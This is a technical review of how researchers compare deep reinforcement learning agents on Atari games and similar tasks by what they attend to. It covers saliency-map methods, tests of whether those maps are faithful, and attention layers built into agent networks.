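# Comparing reinforcement learning agents by what they attend to: methods, findings and causal limits

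## Agents, learning algorithms and the two meanings of attention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a large adjustable function whose workings are hard to infer from the numbers inside it. Researchers have long tested reinforcement learning on old video games. One of the most used is Breakout, a 1970s Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

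Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Breakout agents with several learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms, PPO and QR-DQN, produced agents with similar final scores of around 400 points. Agents with similar scores may still rely on different things on the screen. One might place its paddle using only the ball's path, while another also depends on which bricks remain. This difference would matter if the bricks' appearance changed. To find such differences, researchers compute maps of which parts of the picture influence an agent's output and compare those maps between agents. Most of this work concerns game-playing agents and simulated bodies, so its results may not carry over to physical machines.

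### Observations, rewards and values

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each time step it receives an observation, here a picture of the screen, and picks an action from a fixed list. In Breakout it can move the paddle left or right, launch the ball, or do nothing. The game then returns the next picture and a reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used the change in the game score as the reward and counted every gain as 1 during training, so a seven-point brick was worth no more than a one-point brick. The agent had to work from pixels because it had no access to the game's internal memory, which stores the ball's coordinates.

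A policy is the function an agent uses to turn an observation into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network. Many policies assign a probability to each action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a brick the ball hits 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one it hits immediately.

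A value function predicts the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps following its policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. If the ball is falling towards the left corner and the paddle is in the middle, Q is high for moving left and low for moving right. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average. Predicting value and choosing a move can require different information. For example, the number of bricks left affects how many points the agent can still score, even when the ball's path alone determines where the paddle should go.

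### Four learning algorithms

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) divides deep reinforcement learning methods into value-based, policy-based and actor-critic methods. DQN and QR-DQN are value-based, while A2C and PPO are actor-critic.

A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, trains two outputs together: an actor, which gives a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates V(s). *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced its predecessor, A3C. A2C differs mainly in that its parallel copies of the game update the network in step. To estimate the advantage, the agent plays a few steps, adds the rewards to the critic's discounted estimate for the situation it has reached, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the situation it started from. The update makes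 the action more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. A2C then discards the experience because its update rule assumes data from the current policy, which is called on-policy learning. Successive frames of one game look much alike, and training on them in sequence tends to be unstable, so A2C runs many games at once to give each update a mixture of situations. Beylier and colleagues ran 100 games in parallel.

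PPO, or proximal policy optimization, also has an actor and a critic and also learns from fresh experience, but it makes several passes over each batch before discarding it. Repeated updates on the same data can push a policy much too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deal with this by tracking the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its probability when the agent collected the data. Training then maximises the average of

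min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the estimated advantage and clip holds the ratio within the stated bounds. Take ε = 0.2 and an action that had probability 0.5. If the action turned out well, raising its probability beyond 0.6 brings no further gain; if it turned out badly, nor does lowering it below 0.4. The limit matters in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with no limit at all averaged −0.39.

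DQN, the deep Q-network, predicts Q for every action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from a small share of random moves for exploration. It has no separate policy output. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose the network predicts 2.0 for moving left, the move earns a reward of 1, and the best prediction for the next screen is 1.5. With γ = 0.99 the target is 2.485, so the update raises the prediction. In the later, standard version of DQN, a frozen copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally, supplies the target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that without this copy the target would shift with every update.

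DQN differs most from A2C and PPO in the data it learns from. It stores past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly samples from it at random while learning. Mnih and colleagues argued in 2013 that this lets one step of play feed many updates and breaks up the runs of similar frames. They also wanted to avoid a feedback loop in which an agent that has come to favour moving left gathers mostly left-side experience and could get stuck there. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on DQN, performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off. Because replay means the network trains partly on screens that older versions of the policy produced, DQN needs a learning rule that tolerates such data (off-policy learning). The 2013 agent's buffer held the last million frames, while Beylier and colleagues set theirs to 100,000 steps for the main comparison.

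QR-DQN keeps the replay buffer but changes what the network predicts. DQN learns only the average of an uncertain return. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, trained the network to learn the spread as well, as N quantiles for each action. A quantile is a level below which a given share of outcomes falls. The training loss is asymmetric, which drives each output to its own quantile. For the level that nine returns in ten fall below, the loss penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily per point of error as one that is too high. Suppose one action always yields 2 points and another yields 0 or 4 with equal chance. A perfectly trained DQN would predict 2 for both. QR-DQN would represent them differently but still rank them equally, because, like DQN, it picks the action with the highest mean. The richer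 prediction can therefore affect behaviour only by changing what the network learns during training.

### The standard Atari network

The four algorithms can train almost the same network. Its design dates from the 2015 version of DQN, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layer sizes. (The 2013 network was smaller.)

The console draws a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, which software turns grey and shrinks to 84 by 84. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so the network receives the last four frames, or 28,224 brightness values, a method Echchahed and Castro call frame stacking. The network has no access to colour, so repainting an object changes the input only as much as it changes the object's shade of grey.

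Three convolutional layers come next. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter.

| Layer | Filters or units | Filter size | Step | Resulting grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 |
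| Fully connected | 512 | – | – | – |

After each of these layers the network sets negative values to zero. By the third convolution, each position in the grid depends on a patch of 36 by 36 input pixels, less than half the width of the screen. The 512-unit layer takes in the whole grid, so it is the first layer where the network can relate a ball near the top to a paddle at the bottom.

The algorithms differ in their output layers, or heads. Breakout has four actions, so A2C and PPO output four action probabilities and one state value, while DQN outputs four action values. QR-DQN outputs 200 numbers with the 50 quantiles per action that Beylier and colleagues used. The layers below the heads have the same layout in all of their Atari agents, so the design of those layers can't explain differences between the agents. The weights do differ, because each agent starts from its own random values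 and trains separately.

### Attention weights and saliency

"Attention" has two technical meanings in this field, and they are easy to confuse.

Some networks contain attention layers, which compute numbers called attention weights that set how much each input position contributes to the layer's output. The network uses these weights in its own computation, so a researcher can read them exactly while it runs. However, each set of weights describes only one layer. Later layers may amplify or cancel that layer's output, so a large weight on the bricks does not necessarily mean that the bricks have a large effect on the agent's move.

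To make a saliency map, a researcher takes a trained network and scores each input element by its estimated influence on an output, for instance by blurring a patch and measuring how much the output changes. The network does not use these scores to produce its action. Beylier and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth to check the scores against and that different methods can give different maps. However, anyone with access to a trained network can compute a saliency map for it, even if it has no attention layer, as is the case for the standard Atari network. To get attention weights, researchers would have to add an attention layer before training, and would then be studying a different network.

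In comparison studies, an agent's attention means the share of saliency that falls on an object, such as the ball, or on an input channel, such as vision. If the labelled objects in a set of frames receive 10 units of saliency in total and the ball receives 4, the agent's attention to the ball is 40 per cent. An agent with an attention layer also has attention weights, which may not agree with this share. A high share does not prove that the policy uses the object. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own measure and pair it with tests of behaviour.

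### Interventions and confounders

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. Examples are repainting the game's bricks while leaving the ball, the paddle and the rules alone, and setting one of the network's 512 units to zero. Recording an agent's play is not an intervention because it changes neither the game nor the network.

Researchers intervene because two things can vary together without one causing the other. Breakout displays the score above the wall. Suppose an agent moves its paddle differently when the displayed score is high. The digits may influence it, but every brick the ball destroys both raises the score and opens a gap in the wall, so the agent may be responding to the gaps instead. The destroyed bricks would then be a confounder, a common cause of the high score and the changed play that makes them look directly connected.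 More recordings of ordinary play will not help much, because the score and the gaps nearly always change together in them. Overwriting the digits while leaving the wall untouched separates the two.

Confounders also turn up in comparisons between agents. Beylier and colleagues treat an algorithm as a learning rule together with its settings, which is common practice in benchmarking. On the Atari games, their A2C agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and their PPO agents used 0.98. The reward for hitting a brick 100 steps later is weighted at 0.37 of an immediate reward with the first setting, but only 0.13 with the second. If a PPO agent and an A2C agent differed in their attention to the ball, the cause could be the learning rule or the PPO agent's shorter horizon. To find out, a researcher would have to retrain the PPO agent at 0.99 with everything else unchanged and compute the maps again.

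## Saliency maps computed from a trained agent

Methods for computing saliency maps differ in how they estimate a pixel's influence on the network's output. Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Perturbation methods change part of the image and measure how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides an output score among the pixels. A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what determines the network's output. A map can look sensible without being faithful, and tests of faithfulness are still limited.

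### Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad

The simplest score for pixel i is the slope of the chosen output y with respect to that pixel's brightness xᵢ:

Sᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ

A gradient saliency map shows, for each pixel, the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the linear function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose slopes are the weights w₁ and w₂. If w₁ is 3, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises f by 0.3. In a deep network, the slopes change from picture to picture. Software computes them by working backward from the output, multiplying by each layer's weights and by zero wherever the network had set a negative value to zero. One backward pass gives the whole map. Reinforcement learning papers often call this method Jacobian saliency, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes.

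A slope only describes very small changes. For example, an output might rise with x until x reaches 1 and then stay flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, yet setting x to 0 would reduce the output to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls this problem gradient saturation and warns that it can hide important features.

Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, reduced the speckle by adding random noise to the picture n times and averaging the n gradient maps:

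S(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂y/∂x evaluated at x + noise

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), SmoothGrad gives the sharpest maps when the noise has a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the picture's brightness range. A sharper map is not necessarily more faithful, though. Beylier and colleagues averaged 20 noisy copies when they used SmoothGrad to cross-check their main method.

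### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret. They suspected that following the gradient leads to pictures that no game would ever show. Their alternative is to blur a small region of the frame and measure the effect:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is highest at the chosen point and fades to zero around it, so only the area near that point changes. Blurring the ball makes its position less certain. Covering it with a grey square would remove it, but would also add edges and a shade that the network might respond to.

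Their agents learned with A3C, so each had both a policy output and a value output. The method scores the two separately:

S_policy = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_value = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

In the first formula, π stands for the logits, the raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities, and the double bars mean squaring the differences for all actions and adding them. Greydanus and colleagues moved the blur across an 80 by 80 frame in steps of five pixels, so one map takes about 256 reruns of the network.

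The following invented numbers show the calculation for a Breakout agent.

| Frame | Left | Right | Launch | Nothing | Value | Policy score | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Ball blurred | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.625 | 0.02 |
| Bricks blurred | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Blurring the ball lowers the logit for left by 1 and raises the logit for right by 0.5, so the policy score is ½ (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625. The ball dominates this agent's policy map, while the bricks dominate its value map. Greydanus and colleagues found a similar split in a real agent trained on Breakout. Its policy map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and its value map highlighted the upper left corner of the wall, where the agent was digging a tunnel.

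The method blurs only the latest frame, so its maps can miss information that an agent remembers from earlier ones. In Pong, the agent beat the built-in opponent in more than 95 per cent of games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent was setting up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and barely highlighted the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. However, the agent had a memory, so the ball's low score could mean that the agent had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames.

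### Removing whole objects

A researcher can also remove a complete object. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, did this in chess by taking one piece off the board at a time. They compared their own method with a score from Iyer and colleagues (2018), which is the drop in the value of the chosen action â when the original state s becomes the altered state s′:

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

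Unlike the squared scores, this one keeps its sign, so if removing a ghost from Ms. Pac-Man raises the value of moving left, the ghost's score is negative. The method also gives one score per object, which is easier to compare between agents than scores for thousands of pixels. However, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an object and what to replace it with.

Another weakness of object removal and blurring is that both change only one thing at a time. If either of two chess pieces is enough to protect a square, removing one changes little, so both can get low scores even though the move depends on having at least one of them. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also point out that removing pieces cannot reveal the importance of an empty square.

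### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with an output score, called relevance, and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The number qᵢⱼ measures how much unit i contributed to unit j, and the sum over k covers all of j's inputs. Because each unit's shares add up to one, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation rule. If the value of moving left is 2.0, the relevances of all the pixels also add up to 2.0.

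LRP has several versions because a contribution can be defined in several ways. The basic version, LRP-z, defines it as the input unit's activity multiplied by the connecting weight. If a unit has relevance 10 and two inputs that contribute +3 and −1, the contributions total 2, so LRP-z gives the inputs 15 and −5. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β. At α = 1 and β = 0, it drops negative contributions and gives the inputs 10 and 0. At α = 2 and β = 1, it gives them 20 and −10. All three results add up to 10, so a researcher cannot use conservation to decide which one is right.

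Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method because its maps are sharp and it needs far less computation than perturbation. They used α = 1 and β = 0 for the Atari games, and α = 2 and β = 1 for simulated bodies. In the first layer, they distributed relevance among pixels in proportion to the squared weights alone, so even a black pixel can receive relevance.

### Choosing which output to explain

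For an image classifier, the obvious output to explain is the score of the class it picked. For a reinforcement learning agent, a researcher can choose to explain the value of the selected action, the scores of all actions together, or the state value, and the resulting saliency maps can differ greatly.

Puri and colleagues show this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever move White plays, so both the value score of Greydanus and colleagues and the score of Iyer and colleagues mark it as important. Removing a black pawn does not change the value of the chosen move, but it makes another bishop move more attractive. This changes the overall policy, so the policy map wrongly marks the pawn as important.

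Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), tries to exclude both. It first turns the action values into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The drop in the chosen action's probability, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), measures specificity. To measure relevance, SARFA takes the remaining actions, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes how far this distribution moves. The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The final score combines the two:

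K = 1/(1 + D)

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

Suppose an agent values moving left at 2 and its two other actions at 1 each. Removing object A lowers all three values by 1. The Iyer score is 1 because the chosen action's value falls by 1, but the SARFA score is 0 because the action probabilities stay the same. Removing object B lowers only the value of moving left, from 2 to 1. The Iyer score is again 1, but the probability of moving left falls from 0.576 to 0.333. The balance between the other two actions is unchanged, so K = 1 and the SARFA score is about 0.39.

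Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who each tried 15 puzzles. Players solved 57 per cent of puzzles without a map, 72 per cent with a SARFA map, 41 per cent with a Greydanus map and 25 per cent with an Iyer map. The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but its own figures contradict this. Good maps evidently help people find strong moves, but this is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because a map could point people to the right pieces without reflecting how the program chose its move. Most of the chess results also do not concern a learned policy, because Stockfish is a search program with hand-built evaluation rules.

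A state-value map is still useful for studying why an agent's predicted score is high, but not for studying why the agent moved left.

### Planting a cue with a known location

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a trained agent, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they knew part of it. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent ranked highest. One group of networks learned to copy the expert using frames with these hints. A control group received random hints, so it had to use the game itself. All the agents reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

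The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games tested. They also helped non-experts judge the agents. Of 31 students who watched two Breakout agents, 48 per cent thought the agent with useful hints had the more robust strategy, and 36 per cent chose the control. After they saw the maps, 26 per cent chose the agent with hints and 58 per cent chose the control.

This is good evidence that the blur method can find a strong cue in a fixed place, but the case was easy because the hint pixels revealed the answer. The maps of the agents with useful hints also highlighted the ball in some frames. No one knew how much saliency the ball should have received, so the test could not check the proportions that comparisons between agents depend on. The agents had also learned by imitation, not from rewards.

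### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that works on any network. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. One version of the test randomises the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. The other randomises a single layer and leaves the rest unchanged. A related test compares the original network with one trained on shuffled labels.

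Measuring the change requires care because two maps can have the same bright areas but different fine structure. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by their pixel rankings, structural similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) and edge patterns. They found that guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced maps that hardly depended on the weights or the training data.

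Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images used. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight that object. They built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on these images. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not always prove that a method is useless. Passing proves even less, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

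### Why some LRP maps barely depend on the output

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a mathematical reason why several relevance methods fail. The α = 1, β = 0 rule passes back only positive shares of relevance, so every unit in a lower layer receives a weighted mixture of the relevance from the layer above. Repeated mixing evens out the differences.

A made-up network with two units per layer shows the effect. At each step, the first unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second. The second unit passes 40 per cent to the first unit below and 60 per cent to the second.

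| Layers passed | Starting from "left" | Starting from "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 70 / 30 | 40 / 60 |
| 2 | 61 / 39 | 52 / 48 |
| 3 | 58 / 42 | 56 / 44 |

After three layers, the explanations for opposite moves are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, explanations converge in this way over a long chain of steps that pass back only non-negative shares. In the extreme case, the last layer can only make the whole map brighter or darker. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. LRP-z avoids it, and for networks like the standard Atari one, LRP-z equals the gradient multiplied by the input.

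They confirmed this on image classifiers by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The two maps had an SSIM close to 1 for the failing methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. The α = 2, β = 1 rule also failed, despite its negative shares. The problem also appeared in a small network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, only one layer deeper than the standard Atari network.

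*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that such maps represent the input information a network uses, rather than scores for the inputs. If so, adding up the values over an object may not measure the object's importance.

The finding applies to Beylier and colleagues, who used both of the affected settings, but their methods partly address it. They computed maps for the same set of screens throughout training, so any change over time must come from the weights, though changes in the early layers alone could produce it. They also repeated their main results with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, which Sixt and colleagues' argument does not affect. Those checks measured influence on the 512-unit layer just before the output, so they support claims about what shapes the network's internal representation more than about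 what determines a particular move.

### Benchmarking perturbation maps on Atari

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The methods were the Greydanus blur, SARFA, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Occlusion covers small squares with a flat colour and records the value of the chosen action. RISE covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results. LIME divides the screen into segments, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses.

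The first test was to randomise the agent's weights. Most methods then produced clearly different maps, but the Greydanus maps changed little when only the output layer was random. Replacing the blur with black circles did not help, but scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, largely fixed the problem. The weakness was therefore in which outputs the method scored, as Puri and colleagues had argued. DQN has no separate policy output, so the Greydanus formula had to use all the action values, each of which includes the value of the state.

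The second test started with a completely covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, the most salient first. If the map is faithful, the output should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues measured both the action value Q and an estimate of the advantage, Q minus the average over all actions. They also covered the screen in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the average areas for 1,000 Ms. Pac-Man screens:

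| Map | Q, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q, noise cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

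With a black cover, occlusion did best for Q and SARFA did best for the advantage. The SARFA maps of Ms. Pac-Man that the researchers inspected never highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did. This makes sense, since the score helps predict the agent's future reward but isn't needed to choose a move.

The choice of cover mattered just as much. Black occlusion scored 3.08 when the test covered pixels with black, but 0.54 when it used noise, which is worse than a random map's score. Grey occlusion showed the opposite pattern. A map made by blacking out pixels mainly shows how the network reacts to black pixels, and it scores higher when the test makes the same kind of change. The results also varied widely between screens, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for the 3.08 score.

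No method performed well on every measure. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide first what they want to know, then choose the output and perturbation type to match. Their benchmark covers only DQN agents and perturbation methods, so it does not show how LRP or gradient maps would perform, or whether the same ranking holds for PPO and A2C.

### A game machine with a known mechanism

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) addressed the lack of a correct answer differently, by releasing two software versions of the Atari console through which gradients can flow. When run normally, both matched a reference emulator on 64 games, in every byte of memory and every pixel on screen. Since the console's workings are fully known, a researcher can check whether a gradient map of the console identifies the right cause.

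Maier and colleagues demonstrated this with the joystick in Space Invaders. Pushing it right moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change in the joystick signal does not move it to the next column. A saliency map based on this gradient would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect. They then replaced the jump between columns with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. All of the saliency for a push to the right fell on the cannon, and the gradient gave the correct direction for left and right.

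This system provides a fully known game program but no known policy. To check an agent's saliency map in the same way, researchers would also need to know how the agent's policy turns the screen into a move. The only results so far come from a qualitative gradient study, and Maier and colleagues say they have neither ranked saliency methods nor examined a trained agent.

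## Attention layers inside the policy network

Some researchers build an attention layer into an agent's network so they can plot its weights over the screen. The resulting map may or may not show which parts of the screen influence the agent's actions, depending on how the layer computes the weights and how the rest of the network uses the layer's output.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer usually works on the grid of positions that convolutional layers produce. The network turns each position i into two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ for matching and a value vᵢ, which holds the information to pass on. A third list, the query q, determines which keys match. The layer then computes

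eᵢ = q · kᵢ

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

a = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. The second line applies the softmax function to the matching scores, so the attention weights αᵢ add up to one. The output a is a weighted average of the values.

Suppose the query is (2, 0) and the keys are (1, 0) for the ball, (0.5, 1) for the paddle and (0, 1) for the bricks. The matching scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer can run several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own query. Transformers, which are networks built mainly from attention layers, also divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). In their self-attention layers, every position supplies its own query.

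An attention map shows the weights αᵢ, stretched to the size of the screen, but leaves out the values. The weights are also shares of a fixed total, so an object's weight can change for reasons unrelated to that object. If a second ball with a matching score of 2 appears, the first ball's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40, although its score has not changed.

### An agent that queries the screen

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari agent in which all visual information has to pass through an attention layer. Two convolutional layers and a recurrent layer, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, turn the colour picture into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. Each position has a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120. The network appends to both the same 64 numbers, which encode the position's fixed place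 on the screen. Without this code, averaging over the grid would erase the information about where things were.

The queries come from a second recurrent network, the agent's core, which also produces the policy and the value estimate. At each step, the core's previous state determines four queries of 72 numbers each. The layer returns four weighted averages, which the core receives along with the queries, the last action and the last reward. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention because the queries depend on the agent's memory, not the current picture.

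A query has 8 entries that match content and 64 that match location. If the location entries are zero, the query selects by appearance, and the core can read the object's location from the location code in the answer. If the content entries are zero, the query selects a place, and the answer describes what is there. Mott and colleagues compared how much content and location contributed to each matching score. In the racing game Enduro, one head scanned the horizon with a mixed query and then followed approaching cars mainly by content. Another head attended to the road just ahead of the player's car, mainly by location.

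They trained the agent on 57 games and compared it with two agents with deeper convolutional networks and no attention layer. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, no memory | 284.5% | 1479.5% |
| No attention, with memory | 45.0% | 1222.0% |
| Attention | 407.1% | 1649.0% |

The attention agent therefore did not perform worse overall, but its results varied widely between games. In Chopper Command it scored 12 per cent, while the agent without attention or memory scored 5,885 per cent.

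The attention maps from Mott and colleagues' agent usually highlighted the player's character, enemies and the displayed score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the attention weights followed possible future paths through the maze. In Breakout, they were spread around the ball until it passed a certain point, then narrowed to a spot on its path. The paddle moved when the ball reached that spot, which Mott and colleagues call a tripwire. They inferred the spot's role from watching the maps alongside the play, so the paddle might have moved at the same moment without the narrowing.

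They also ran three checks on the maps. In the first, they pasted a fish into the picture in Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where no fish appears in training. The map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The shot couldn't destroy the fish, which existed only in the picture, so the agent turned back and fired again. The fish therefore influenced the agent's actions, and this influence must have passed through the attention layer, the only route from the picture to the core. But it may not have passed through the brightest position on the map, because the layers before attention can spread information about the fish to neighbouring positions.

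In the second check, they applied the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues to Ms. Pac-Man. The policy saliency map matched one attention head and the value saliency map matched another. They showed examples of the match but gave no overall measure of agreement.

The third check set every weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest. The agent kept 88 per cent of its original score in Breakout, 89 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man and 98 per cent in Space Invaders, and its score rose to 116 per cent of the original in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. Positions with very small weights evidently matter little to this agent, but the check does not show whether larger weights mean greater importance among the remaining positions.

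### Top-down and bottom-up attention

To test whether the top-down queries helped, Mott and colleagues trained two more agents whose attention weights depended on the visual layers alone. One used a fixed query learned during training. The other had no query and computed each weight from the length of the key.

| Game | Top-down | Fixed query | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
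| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3512.8% | 1798.1% | 2395.2% |

Mott and colleagues report that scores dropped significantly in six of the seven games when they removed top-down queries. Their figures support this for five games, since the Enduro scores are nearly equal. In Seaquest the fixed query did far better, and they suggest this is because enemies there follow a set pattern, so the agent has little need for sequential decisions. However, the top-down design scored 546.5 per cent in Seaquest in the 57-game comparison, nearly twenty times its score in this test, so the result for a single game may depend heavily on the training run. The top-down design's advantage in the other five games is large enough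 to suggest that memory-based queries help, at least in this architecture.

### Attention in a PPO network and human gaze

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, made a smaller change. They inserted an attention module between the convolutional and fully connected layers of the standard Atari network and trained it with PPO. The module has no query and no memory. It computes a number xᵢ for each position from the features there, converts it into a weight, and multiplies the features by that weight:

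wᵢ = ln(1 + exp xᵢ)

These weights do not have to add up to one, so the module can raise one position's weight without lowering the others. Forcing them to add up to one reduced scores in five of the six games tested.

Nikulin and colleagues trained five agents for each design and game. The simpler design, Sparse FLS, scored about the same as the unmodified network in Breakout (624 against 618) and BeamRider (6,634 against 6,949), and higher on average in the other four games, though scores varied widely. Its attention maps are coarse because each position depends on a large patch of the screen. A second design, Dense FLS, uses smaller patches and gives much sharper maps, but to fit into memory it sums the features across all positions, which discards their locations. It scored only 866 in BeamRider. Adding the same summing step to Sparse FLS also lowered its scores in every game, so the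 loss of location probably explains much of the gap between the two designs.

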